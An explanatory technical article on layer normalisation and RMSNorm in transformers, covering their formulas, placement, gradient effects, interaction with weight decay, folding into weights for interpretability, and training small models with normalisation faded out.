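# Layer normalisation in transformers: its role in training and in interpreting small models

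## What layer normalisation computes and where it sits in a transformer

Layer normalisation (layer norm or LN) is an operation in a neural network that shifts a list of numbers so that their mean is zero and divides them so that their standard deviation is one. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed it in *Layer Normalization* to shorten training, mostly for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. It is now a standard part of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and a typical transformer applies it dozens of times between input and prediction.

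Developers include layer normalisation because it steadies the gradients during training. It also makes it harder to work out from individual weights how a trained model arrives at its answers. Dividing by the standard deviation mostly causes both effects.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. In a small transformer, that vector might have 768 entries. Each layer has two sublayers. The first holds several attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's. The second is a feed-forward layer, a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately with the same weights.

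Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it started from. For each token, the running total is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their paper, from the AI company Anthropic, supplied much of the vocabulary for interpreting small transformers. In that vocabulary, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

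After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns each token's stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69.

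### The formula, worked through

For a token vector x with d entries,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

Here μ is the average of the entries and σ, the scale, is their standard deviation. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model learns the gain γ and the bias β, which are vectors whose entries usually start at one and zero respectively. These vectors are the same for every token, but the layer computes the scale afresh for each token from that token's own vector. The constant ε, often about a millionth, prevents division by zero when all the entries are equal.

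With gain one and bias zero, layer normalisation turns the vector (5, 3, 1, −1) into (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). It first subtracts the mean, 2, which leaves (3, 1, −1, −3). The squares of these numbers average 5, so it then divides each number by √5, about 2.24.

Doubling the input to (10, 6, 2, −2) doubles the mean to 4, the deviations to (6, 2, −2, −6) and the scale to 4.47, so the output stays the same. The match is not quite exact because of ε, but a millionth is negligible next to a variance of 5. Adding 7 to every entry of the original vector also leaves the output unchanged, because the mean rises by 7 and the deviations stay the same.

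Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, asked whether both of these properties earn their keep. They guessed that insensitivity to rescaling did the useful work and that subtracting the mean was dispensable, so they dropped it:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε )

For the vector (5, 3, 1, −1), the squares add up to 36 and average 9, so RMSNorm divides each entry by 3 and outputs (1.67, 1, 0.33, −0.33). As with LN, doubling the input doesn't change the output. Adding 7 to every entry, which has no effect under LN, changes the RMSNorm output to (1.29, 1.08, 0.86, 0.65). RMSNorm and LN give identical outputs when the vector's mean is already zero.

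Zhang and Sennrich's experiments supported the guess. A recurrent English-to-German translation model with RMSNorm had BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets, compared with 22.6 and 23.6 with LN. A thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LN. Across all the models they tried, RMSNorm cut running time by between 7 and 64 per cent at about the same quality.

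### Every token on a sphere

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) explains the formula geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the space perpendicular to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), since the entries of the centred vector add up to zero. This removes the original vector's component along the all-ones direction.

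Leaving ε aside, dividing by σ then gives every token's vector the same length, √d. The squared length of the centred vector is Σ (xᵢ − μ)², which equals dσ², so its length is √d times σ before the division and √d after it. In the example, the squared entries of the output are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, which add up to 4, so the length is √4 = 2.

Vectors with four entries are easy to picture, because after centring they lie in a three-dimensional space. LN places each of them on a sphere of radius 2, so two tokens can differ only in their position on that sphere. The geometry is the same with 768 entries, where the radius is about 27.7. LN keeps the direction of each centred vector and discards its length.

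LN maps many different inputs to the same output. Brody and colleagues consider the plane of vectors a·v + c·(1, 1, …, 1), where v is any mean-zero direction. LN sends this plane to two opposite points, one for positive a and one for negative a. For example, (5, 3, 1, −1), (10, 6, 2, −2) and (12, 10, 8, 6) map to one point, and (−1, 1, 3, 5) maps to the opposite point.

RMSNorm skips the projection and puts tokens on a sphere of radius √d in the full space. The radius matters. When Zhang and Sennrich divided by the Euclidean length instead, which gives a radius of 1 regardless of d, the first of those translation scores fell to 20.7, below the 21.7 of the same model without normalisation. The gain and bias then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and shift it. They are the same for every token, so they cannot restore a particular token's original length.

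### Before the sublayer or after it

Ba and colleagues normalised the weighted sums going into a layer's neurons, after the weight matrix and before the non-linear function. In that position, doubling the whole weight matrix has no effect on the output. They pointed out that this is no longer true if the normalisation comes before the weights. Transformers use this second order, normalising before each sublayer's weights.

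*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) compares the two classic positions for layer normalisation relative to the residual stream. Post-LN, used in the original 2017 transformer, adds the sublayer's output to the stream and then normalises the sum, so x becomes LN(x + F(x)), where F is either sublayer. Pre-LN normalises only the copy of the stream that the sublayer reads, so x becomes x + F(LN(x)).

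Suppose the stream is (5, 3, 1, −1) and, in either arrangement, the sublayer adds (1, −1, 1, −1). Under pre-LN the new stream is the plain sum (6, 2, 2, −2). Under post-LN that sum has mean 2 and scale 2.83, so the new stream is (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). The earlier contents remain, but LN has shrunk them by a factor that depends on what the sublayer just added. The residual stream is therefore a simple running total only in pre-LN models. In those models the stream also keeps its length, although LN removes that information from each sublayer's input.

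Pre-LN does not limit the length of the residual stream. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the stream's variance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the start of training, the variance grew roughly in proportion to depth, and as training went on the growth became exponential. Pre-LN models therefore need one more normalisation, the final layer norm, just before the unembedding. (A post-LN model doesn't need it, because its last sublayer already ends in a layer norm.) The twelve-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 25 layer norms, two per layer plus the final one. Because of the final layer norm, doubling the final residual stream does not change the logits, so a model cannot become more confident just by making that vector longer.

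Newer models use two more placements, both of which normalise a sublayer's output before it is added to the residual stream. In the table, LN stands for either layer normalisation or RMSNorm.

| Placement | New residual stream | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | LN(x + F(x)) | original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-LN | x + F(LN(x)) | GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS |
| Peri-LN | x + LN(F(LN(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 |
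| Output only | x + LN(F(x)) | OLMo 2 |

Pre-LN is clearly the most common placement. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for post-LN but still calls pre-LN the default in modern language models, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves post-LN out of its analysis because modern transformers have replaced it. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) surveyed sixteen models with downloadable weights. Twelve normalise only the input of each sublayer, two (Gemma 2 and GLM-4) normalise both input and output, and the two sizes of OLMo 2 normalise only the output. Kim and colleagues classify OLMo 2 as peri-LN, but this looks like a mistake, or at least a loose use of the term. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026) also describes OLMo 2 as normalising after the attention and feed-forward layers instead of before them, but still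 inside the residual branch.

All of this concerns open models. OpenAI, as Raschka notes, has not published full specifications for its recent proprietary ones.

It is less clear whether pre-LN deserves its lead. Kim and colleagues trained models with five random seeds for each placement, and peri-LN beat pre-LN on the average of five benchmarks by about two points at 400 million parameters and about three at 1.5 billion. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for each placement and also found peri-LN ahead, by 51.6 to 48.0 at 1.3 billion parameters. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports that pre-norm and post-norm perform almost equally when all layers train together, but that post-norm does better when the model starts shallow and gains layers in stages.

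The choice of formula is more settled. According to Raschka, Llama, Gemma and most other current models use RMSNorm. Models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation used LN, which subtracts the mean. But interpretability researchers still often study GPT-2, so both formulas matter here.

### What folds into the weights

Batch normalisation, the older method that Ba and colleagues set out to improve on, computes a mean and standard deviation for each unit across many training examples, rather than across units. After training, the network uses stored values of both. If a unit's stored mean is 4 and its stored standard deviation is 2, an input of 5 always becomes 0.5 and an input of 10 always becomes 3. This is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can be merged into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer. LN does the same computation in training and in use, with a new mean and scale for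 every token.

Elhage and colleagues thought it might be worth training transformers with batch normalisation for this reason alone. But batch normalisation works less well in transformers. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute its poorer results in language models to differences between the data statistics in training and in use.

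Most of LN does fold away, all the same. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean and diag(γ) the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. A sublayer in a pre-LN model starts by multiplying LN(x) by some weight matrix W and adding a bias b, so it computes

W·LN(x) + b = (1/σ) · [W diag(γ) C] x + [Wβ + b]

The two terms in square brackets are constant after training, so they can replace W and b. Centring, gain and bias are then no longer separate steps.

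For example, let one row of weights be (1, 2, 0, 0), the gain (2, 1, 1, 1), the LN bias (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and b zero. Multiplying the row by the gain gives (2, 2, 0, 0). Subtracting the row's average of 1 centres it, giving (1, 1, −1, −1). The dot product of this row with the earlier example (5, 3, 1, −1) is 8. Dividing by the scale of 2.24 gives 3.58, and adding the folded bias of 0.5 gives 4.08. Computing LN in full and then applying the original row also gives 4.08.

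The factor 1/σ stays outside the brackets because σ depends on x, so no choice of fixed weights can absorb it. LN gives the same result for x and 2x. If multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant did the same for every x, the matrix would have to send every x to zero, and the output would not depend on the input. LN's output does depend on the direction of x, so no fixed matrix and constant can reproduce it. Only replacing σ with a constant makes this possible. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) does this, and then folds the constant into W along with the gain.

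The first layer can be an exception, because the stream there may hold only a token's embedding and the vocabulary is finite. Elhage and colleagues therefore normalise every vector in the embedding table in advance and omit that layer norm. In post-LN models, the gain is harder to fold into the weights, because the normalised vector goes into the next sublayer and also continues along the stream, where no weight matrix can absorb the gain.

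### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head has four weight matrices. For each token j, it computes a query W_Q xⱼ, a key W_K xⱼ and a value W_V xⱼ. The attention score from token i to token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, usually divided by a constant. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights A that add up to one for each i. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the stream of token i.

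Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_OV = W_O W_V

The first product, the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what the head outputs when it attends to a given token. In their typical small model, each product is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64, because queries, keys and values have only 64 entries. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables with an entry for each pair of tokens. A large entry in the OV table means that attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

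They derived all this while leaving layer norm out. Putting it back into a pre-LN model, with gain folded in, bias terms set aside and x̃ for the centred stream, gives

score(i, j) ∝ x̃ᵢᵀ W_QK x̃ⱼ / (σᵢ σⱼ), and output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV x̃ⱼ / σⱼ

The two products are still fixed tables, but they become harder to interpret because each value read from them is now divided by a number that depends on everything in the token's residual stream at that point, including parts that the head otherwise ignores.

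Several recent models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, apply another RMSNorm to the queries and keys inside each head, a step called QK-norm. When the head's input has already gone through RMSNorm, as in Qwen3, the input's scale cancels out of the score. The score is instead divided by the lengths of the query and the key, which depend only on the parts of the residual stream that W_Q and W_K project into them.

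## How layer norm steadies gradients and interacts with weight decay

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes the gradients from the output backwards, multiplying by the derivative of each operation it passes. Layer norm fixes the size of the vectors in the forward pass, and its derivative also resizes the gradients in the backward pass.

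### The derivative

Leave out the gain, the bias and ε, and write y = (x − μ)/σ for the output. Suppose that one input entry xⱼ rises slightly. The output entry yⱼ rises at the rate 1/σ. The mean rises at the rate 1/d, which lowers every output entry at the rate 1/(dσ). The scale changes at the rate yⱼ/d, which moves each output entry yᵢ at the rate −yᵢyⱼ/(dσ). Added together, these effects give the matrix that Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, derive:

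∂y/∂x = (1/σ) · [ I − (1/d) 11ᵀ − (1/d) yyᵀ ]

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is the all-ones vector. Both 1 and y have squared length d, so the two subtracted terms are projections onto 1 and y. The matrix removes a gradient's components along 1 and y and divides the rest by the scale.

The earlier vector (5, 3, 1, −1) has scale 2.24. If the incoming gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0), removing the two components leaves (0.30, −0.40, −0.10, 0.20), and dividing by the scale gives (0.13, −0.18, −0.04, 0.09). Larger activations get smaller gradients. Doubling the input to (10, 6, 2, −2) leaves the output unchanged but doubles the scale, which halves the gradient.

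The gradient with respect to the input is also perpendicular to the input. The dot product of (0.30, −0.40, −0.10, 0.20) with the input (5, 3, 1, −1) is zero, and it would be zero for any incoming gradient, because lengthening the input does not change the output and so cannot change the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues use this fact to explain how the final layer norm controls the size of the logits, which is covered in the next section. For RMSNorm, the derivative has the same form without the all-ones term.

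### Gradients at the start of training

In a pre-LN model, the gradient has a route back to the embeddings that avoids every layer norm except the final one, because each sublayer only adds to the residual stream. A post-LN model has no such route. Xiong and colleagues analysed the effect of this difference at initialisation. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed a single attention head per layer, random Gaussian inputs, and query and key matrices set to zero, so that attention is uniform.

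Under post-LN, the vector entering the last layer norm has an expected squared length of 1.5d at any depth. The normalised stream contributes d and the feed-forward layer adds half as much again. Under pre-LN nothing resets the stream, and after L layers its expected squared length lies between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d. With twelve layers, that puts the scale of the final layer norm somewhere between 2.6 and 4.4, against about 1.2 for the last layer norm of the post-LN model. Since the derivative contains 1/σ, the gradients behind it are smaller by the same factor. For the last feed-forward weight matrix W, Xiong and colleagues prove these bounds, which hold with high probability:

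post-LN: ‖∂L/∂W‖ ≤ O( d √(ln d) ), and pre-LN: ‖∂L/∂W‖ ≤ O( d √(ln d / L) )

In each bound, the L on the left is the loss and the L under the square root is the number of layers. These are upper bounds, but measurements agreed with them. In translation models with six to fourteen layers in each of the encoder and decoder, the norm of this gradient stayed near 1.6 under post-LN and fell as the number of layers increased under pre-LN. Within a six-layer model, the gradients grew towards the output under post-LN but were nearly the same size in every layer under pre-LN.

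Large gradients near the output mean that a high learning rate can destabilise training at the start. Training therefore usually begins with warm-up, which raises the learning rate linearly from almost zero to its maximum over a few thousand steps. Xiong and colleagues trained a post-LN model to translate German into English with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. The model reached a BLEU score of about 34 with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001.

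Like Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) failed without warm-up, scoring barely above zero after 15 epochs. This counts against an earlier explanation that warm-up protects Adam from its own noisy early estimates, because SGD keeps no such estimates.

The pre-LN model reached about 34 with no warm-up at all, and its ninth checkpoint nearly matched the post-LN model's fifteenth. On BERT, a pre-LN model trained without warm-up at a learning rate of 0.0003, a rate at which the post-LN model diverged. (The paper credits pre-LN with a 40 per cent speed-up here, yet the sentence gives it 700,000 updates and post-LN 500,000 for a similar loss. The two names have presumably changed places.)

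Gradient size may not fully explain why post-LN models are hard to train. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) finds that gradients vanish in the post-LN decoder, the half of a translation model that writes the output, but not in the encoder, which reads the input. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes another explanation, an "amplification effect" in which a post-LN model depends more heavily on its sublayers' outputs, so a change in the weights shifts the final output more. Xiong and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The newest feed-forward output makes up a third of the squared length under post-LN however deep the model is, while under pre-LN its share shrinks with depth. Under both explanations, small early steps should help, so the success of warm-up isn't evidence for one over the other.

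### Later in training

We can learn little about a model that has trained for weeks from calculations at initialisation. Kim and colleagues, who measured the growing variance under pre-LN described in the previous section, also worked out how that growth affects gradients. Let h be the hidden activations inside a feed-forward layer and a the layer's output. Under pre-LN, the gradient of the layer's output weights is proportional to ‖h‖, so a very large activation produces a very large gradient. Under peri-LN, the derivative of the second normalisation divides by the size of a. The bound on the gradient becomes proportional to ‖h‖/‖a‖, which stays under control because a grows along with h. Under post-LN, the divisor is ‖x + a‖, where x is the residual stream, so a large x can make the gradient vanish.

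Kim and colleagues' training runs mostly support this. Pre-LN and post-LN runs had many spikes in the gradient norm and peri-LN runs had few, even with the gain of the extra normalisation fixed at one. At 3.2 billion parameters, the average evaluation loss was 3.11 for peri-LN, 3.20 for pre-LN and 4.43 for post-LN. These averages exclude runs that diverged, which were mostly pre-LN, so they probably make pre-LN look better than it was. In the group's 1.5-billion-parameter pre-LN model, gradients at initialisation grew on the way back to the early layers, whereas Xiong and colleagues had found them nearly level in a much smaller model.

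*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves a limit on how fast hidden states can grow under peri-LN and shows that pre-LN has no such limit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, also reports more stable training after switching to output-only normalisation and adding QK-norm. It measures instability with a spike score, the percentage of steps on which a quantity lies at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. The two changes together cut the score for gradients from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither gave good results alone.

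### Forward pass or backward pass?

Ba and colleagues proposed LN to steady the activations. Xu and colleagues suspected that its effect on gradients mattered more, and they built DetachNorm to separate the two effects. DetachNorm computes the same output as LN without gain and bias, but backpropagation treats the mean and standard deviation as constants, so the derivative is (1/σ)·I, without the two projections. Xu and colleagues also trained models with only the mean or only the standard deviation detached, and models with ordinary LN, all without gain and bias.

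| Task and number of layers | No normalisation | LN | LN, no gain or bias | Both detached | Mean detached | Standard deviation detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (12) | diverged | 28.3 | 28.4 | diverged | 28.3 | diverged |
| German–English (12) | 34.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| English–Vietnamese (12) | 28.4 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Wikipedia text, lower is better (12) | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
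| Film reviews, two classes (4) | 76.85 | 77.21 | 76.66 | 76.40 | 75.02 | 77.04 |
| Film reviews, five classes (4) | 38.55 | 39.23 | 40.54 | 40.04 | 40.99 | 41.74 |
| Handwritten digits (3) | 99.14 | 99.13 | 99.09 | 99.10 | 99.25 | 99.10 |
| Sentence parsing (3) | 88.31 | 89.12 | 89.19 | 89.79 | 89.45 | 89.80 |

The translation rows show BLEU scores, the Wikipedia row shows bits per character, and the rest show the percentage correct. The digit and parsing models are not transformers.

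In the 12-layer models, detaching both the mean and the standard deviation removed the benefit of LN. Nearly all of the loss came from detaching the standard deviation. Detaching the mean made almost no difference, which fits Zhang and Sennrich's finding that RMSNorm can do without the mean. In the small models, however, detaching the standard deviation often helped slightly.

DetachNorm gives the optimiser a wrong gradient, because it leaves out some of the effects of x on the loss. Its failure shows that a network which normalises its activations needs the correct derivative to train well, but the normalised activations could still be useful once the derivative is right. The experiment is therefore not enough to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that forward normalisation has little to do with LN's success.

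The result on gain and bias is easier to accept. Dropping them improved four of the eight scores, left two the same and worsened two. On English–Vietnamese and Wikipedia text, the models with gain and bias had lower training loss but higher validation loss, a sign of overfitting. At a far larger scale, the OLMo 2 developers saw no difference between LN without learned parameters and RMSNorm with a learned gain.

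### Scale invariance

The same reasoning applies to weights. As Ba and colleagues pointed out, rescaling a whole weight matrix W changes nothing if a normalisation follows directly after it, with no bias in between. The loss then satisfies L(αW) = L(W) for any positive number α, a property called scale invariance. Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

∇L(αW) = (1/α) ∇L(W)

Halving the weights W leaves the function unchanged and doubles the gradient. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows how this affects the learning rate. Because only the direction of W matters, the effect of a step depends on its size relative to W. Under SGD with learning rate η, halving W doubles the step, which makes it four times as large relative to W, so the direction changes four times as fast. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖W‖². Adam cancels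 the change in gradient size, so its effective learning rate is η/‖W‖, which only doubles when W is halved.

When weights are scale-invariant, weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking them. It cannot keep the learned function simple, which is how practitioners usually justify it, because the smaller weights compute the same function. In van Laarhoven's experiments on an image classifier with batch normalisation, different pairs of learning rate and weight decay produced roughly the same test error whenever they gave the same effective learning rate.

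Only some of a transformer's weight matrices are scale-invariant. With QK-norm, the query and key matrices are, up to ε. So is the last matrix of a sublayer whose output is normalised, if it has no bias. In an ordinary pre-LN model, the normalisation comes before the weights, so halving both W_Q and W_K cuts every attention score to a quarter. LN instead cancels the scale of the residual stream, and hence of the embeddings.

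### Halving the embeddings

Consider the first attention layer of a small model, with just three token vectors:

- x₁ = (3, 1, −1, −3), the token doing the attending
- x₂ = (3, −1, 1, −3)
- x₃ = (1, −3, 3, −1)

The vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ each have mean zero and scale √5. Let W_QK be the identity matrix divided by 4, and let x₁ attend only to x₂ and x₃. The dot product of x₁ with x₂ is 16 and with x₃ it is 0.

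Without LN the two scores are 4 and 0, and the softmax gives x₂ an attention weight of 0.98. If weight decay halves all the embeddings, the dot product of x₁ with x₂ falls to 4 and the score to 1, a quarter of what it was, because both vectors have shrunk. The attention weight drops to 0.73, so the head loses much of its ability to pick out x₂. The values it copies are also half as large.

With LN, each dot product is divided by both scales. The score for x₂ is 16/5/4 = 0.8, which gives an attention weight of 0.69. Halving the embeddings reduces the dot product from 16 to 4 and the product of the scales from 5 to 1.25, so the score and the attention weight stay the same.

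Without LN, the gradient of the score with respect to x₁ is W_QK x₂, so halving the embeddings halves the gradient. With LN, halving them doubles the gradient, because the derivative contains a factor of 1/σ and σ halves too. Weight decay on the embeddings therefore weakens the signal in a model without LN, and other weights must grow to compensate, whereas in a model with LN it speeds up the embeddings' learning. This difference also matters for the list-sorting transformer discussed later.

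The invariance is exact only in the first layer, and only if any position vectors shrink too. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier sublayers, which have not shrunk. Halving the embeddings then doubles the size of those outputs relative to the embeddings, which changes the direction of the stream.

### Weight decay as a second learning rate

Without weight decay, scale-invariant weights grow longer during training. Their gradient is perpendicular to them, for the same reason that no gradient flows along x, and a step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that, in an image network trained without weight decay, this growth cut the effective learning rate to a tenth within 50 epochs.

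Weight decay counteracts the growth in the weights that updates cause. AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, multiplies the weights W by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, and then subtracts η times an update U of roughly constant size. The update adds about η²‖U‖² to the squared length of the weights, and the decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when ‖W‖² is proportional to η/λ, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). Quadrupling λ therefore halves ‖W‖ and doubles the relative step. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes weight decay as mainly a secondary learning-rate setting.

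In the best test of this idea in language models, *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on very different schedules of learning rate and weight size, adjusted so that the ratio η/‖W‖ matched at every step. Across 26 comparisons on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025. Changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups moved the loss by more than 0.01. They then trained one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none, changing only the second model's learning rate to match the ratio. The loss curves differed by an average of 0.0048, so nearly all of weight decay's effect on the loss in that comparison came through the effective learning rate.

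Scale invariance alone can't explain such a close match, because these transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Liu and colleagues also found that fixing the RMSNorm gains, which makes a model more nearly invariant, increased the average gap from 0.0052 to 0.0184 in a model without QK-norm. They leave the cause open. The regularity is still useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning the effective learning rate and the steady-state weight norm in two separate sweeps, instead of a more compute-intensive joint search over learning rate and weight decay.

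The effect can also persist after weight decay stops. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied decay only early in training, with the Muon optimiser. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weight norms were 12–16 per cent of their no-decay values when the decay stopped, and still only 60–66 per cent of those values at the end of training. In a smaller model, steps also stayed larger relative to the weights until the end, though by less than expected from the norms alone.

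### When the weights get too small

Shrinking scale-invariant weights also makes the loss more sharply curved around them. Differentiating the gradient relation again shows that curvature grows as 1/α², so halving the weights quadruples it. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) combine these two facts to derive a minimum safe length for the weights, below which they predict sudden jumps in the loss.

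Their cleanest evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits. Stronger weight decay made loss spikes more pronounced in networks with LN or batch normalisation, but not in the same network without normalisation. The loss of a 187-million-parameter transformer also spiked more often as they raised the decay from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, and less often when they exempted the feed-forward weights. Those settings are five and ten times the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues and the OLMo 2 developers used, so the transformer result is evidence of a risk at extreme settings.

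The OLMo 2 developers found that an ordinary weight decay of 0.1 steadily shrank the embeddings while the gradient norm rose. They attribute the rise to the 1/σ factor in the derivative. In the early layers the residual stream is little more than the embedding, so a small embedding means a small σ and a large gradient. The spike score was 0.16 with decay on the embeddings and 0.092 without, and OLMo 2 exempts them from decay. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on a related model, had found that decaying the embeddings slightly improved performance, and that model decays all its parameters. The two findings can both be right, since a run can spike more often and still end at much the same loss.

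## Training small models without layer norm

Leaving out layer norm can affect training in three ways. The model may fail to train, with a loss that explodes or never falls. It may learn more slowly and need more steps to reach the same loss. Or it may generalise differently, with a better or worse loss on new text than its training loss suggests. Slow learning and poor generalisation can both raise the validation loss at a single point in training, so distinguishing them also requires the training loss and the length of the run.

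### Fading normalisation out

Kanavalau and colleagues keep normalisation for the start of training and then fade it out. Their layer, TaperNorm, mixes RMSNorm with a fixed rescaling:

TaperNorm(x; g) = g · γ ⊙ x / r(x) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ x

Here r(x) is the root mean square of x, and g is a gate that all the fading layers share. The layer is ordinary RMSNorm when g is 1, but when g is 0 it only multiplies x by fixed numbers, which can be folded into the next weight matrix.

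The gate stays at 1 for the first 5 per cent of training, while the learning rate warms up. Each layer then sets its constant c and copies its gain γ into the second gain γ̃. After that, c stays fixed, training continues to update both gains, and the gate falls to 0 along a cosine curve over the rest of the run.

The choice of c makes the two branches agree as closely as possible, in the least-squares sense, when the fade begins:

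c = E[ ‖γ ⊙ x‖² / r(x) ] / E[ ‖γ ⊙ x‖² ]

The constant c is an average of 1/r(x), weighted by each vector's squared length. Suppose the gain is one, half the tokens have scale 1 and the other half have scale 3. The weights are then in the ratio 1 to 9, so c = (1 × 1 + 9 × ⅓)/10 = 0.4. RMSNorm gives every token a scale of 1, while the fixed rescaling gives the short tokens 0.4 and the long ones 1.2. Halfway through the fade, the mixture gives 0.7 and 1.1. The differences in length that RMSNorm removes return gradually, which gives the other weights time to adapt.

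The gate stays above one half until the middle of the fade, so the method tests whether a small model still needs normalisation by the end of training. It provides little evidence about whether the model could have started training without normalisation.

### Logit growth without a final layer norm

With a final layer norm, lengthening the last residual stream, h, cannot lower the loss. Without that layer norm, the logits are z = Wh, where W is the unembedding, so doubling h doubles every logit.

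The gradient of the cross-entropy loss ℓ with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities p, minus 1 in the position of the correct token y. Taking the dot product of the gradient at h with h itself shows how the loss responds to lengthening h:

⟨∇ₕℓ, h⟩ = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z_y

The sum is the average logit, weighted by probability. If the correct token has the highest logit, this average is lower than z_y, so subtracting z_y from it gives a negative number. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this difference is at most −(1 − p_y)m, where m is the correct token's lead over the runner-up. Because the difference is negative, a small gradient step makes h longer.

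Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0), and the first token is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the probability to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14, although the ranking of the tokens has not changed. The correct token's probability never reaches 1, so scaling the logits up further always lowers the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing".

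The effect reverses when the model is wrong. If the third token had been correct, doubling the logits would have raised the loss from 2.41 to 4.14. Over a body of text, the two effects cancel once the model's probabilities match the true ones. The proof therefore explains why logits grow as predictions improve, but it doesn't show that they must grow without limit. A final layer norm doesn't cap the logits either, since its gain and the unembedding can still grow.

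Kanavalau and colleagues replace the final layer norm's control over length with an auxiliary loss, λ(r(h) − s)², averaged over tokens. The target s is a running average of the scale of h, frozen when the fade begins, and λ is 0.1 in their small models. The gradient of this term points along h, so the loss shortens vectors that are too long and lengthens those that are too short.

When the final norm was faded out without the auxiliary loss, the logits grew rapidly. Gradient sizes across the network also fell into two groups, depending on whether the model still had its final norm. Adding the loss strongly suppressed the logit growth and removed most of the difference in gradients. These runs used no weight decay, which might have slowed the growth by shrinking the weights. The paper's table of final losses leaves out the runs without the auxiliary loss, so it is unclear how much the growth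 harmed prediction.

### The TinyStories runs

Kanavalau and colleagues trained eight-layer pre-LN models with RMSNorm on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that OpenAI's models wrote in simple English. They used six random seeds for each setting. The table gives the mean validation loss. The auxiliary loss was active in both faded versions.

| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Internal norms removed | All norms removed |
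|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
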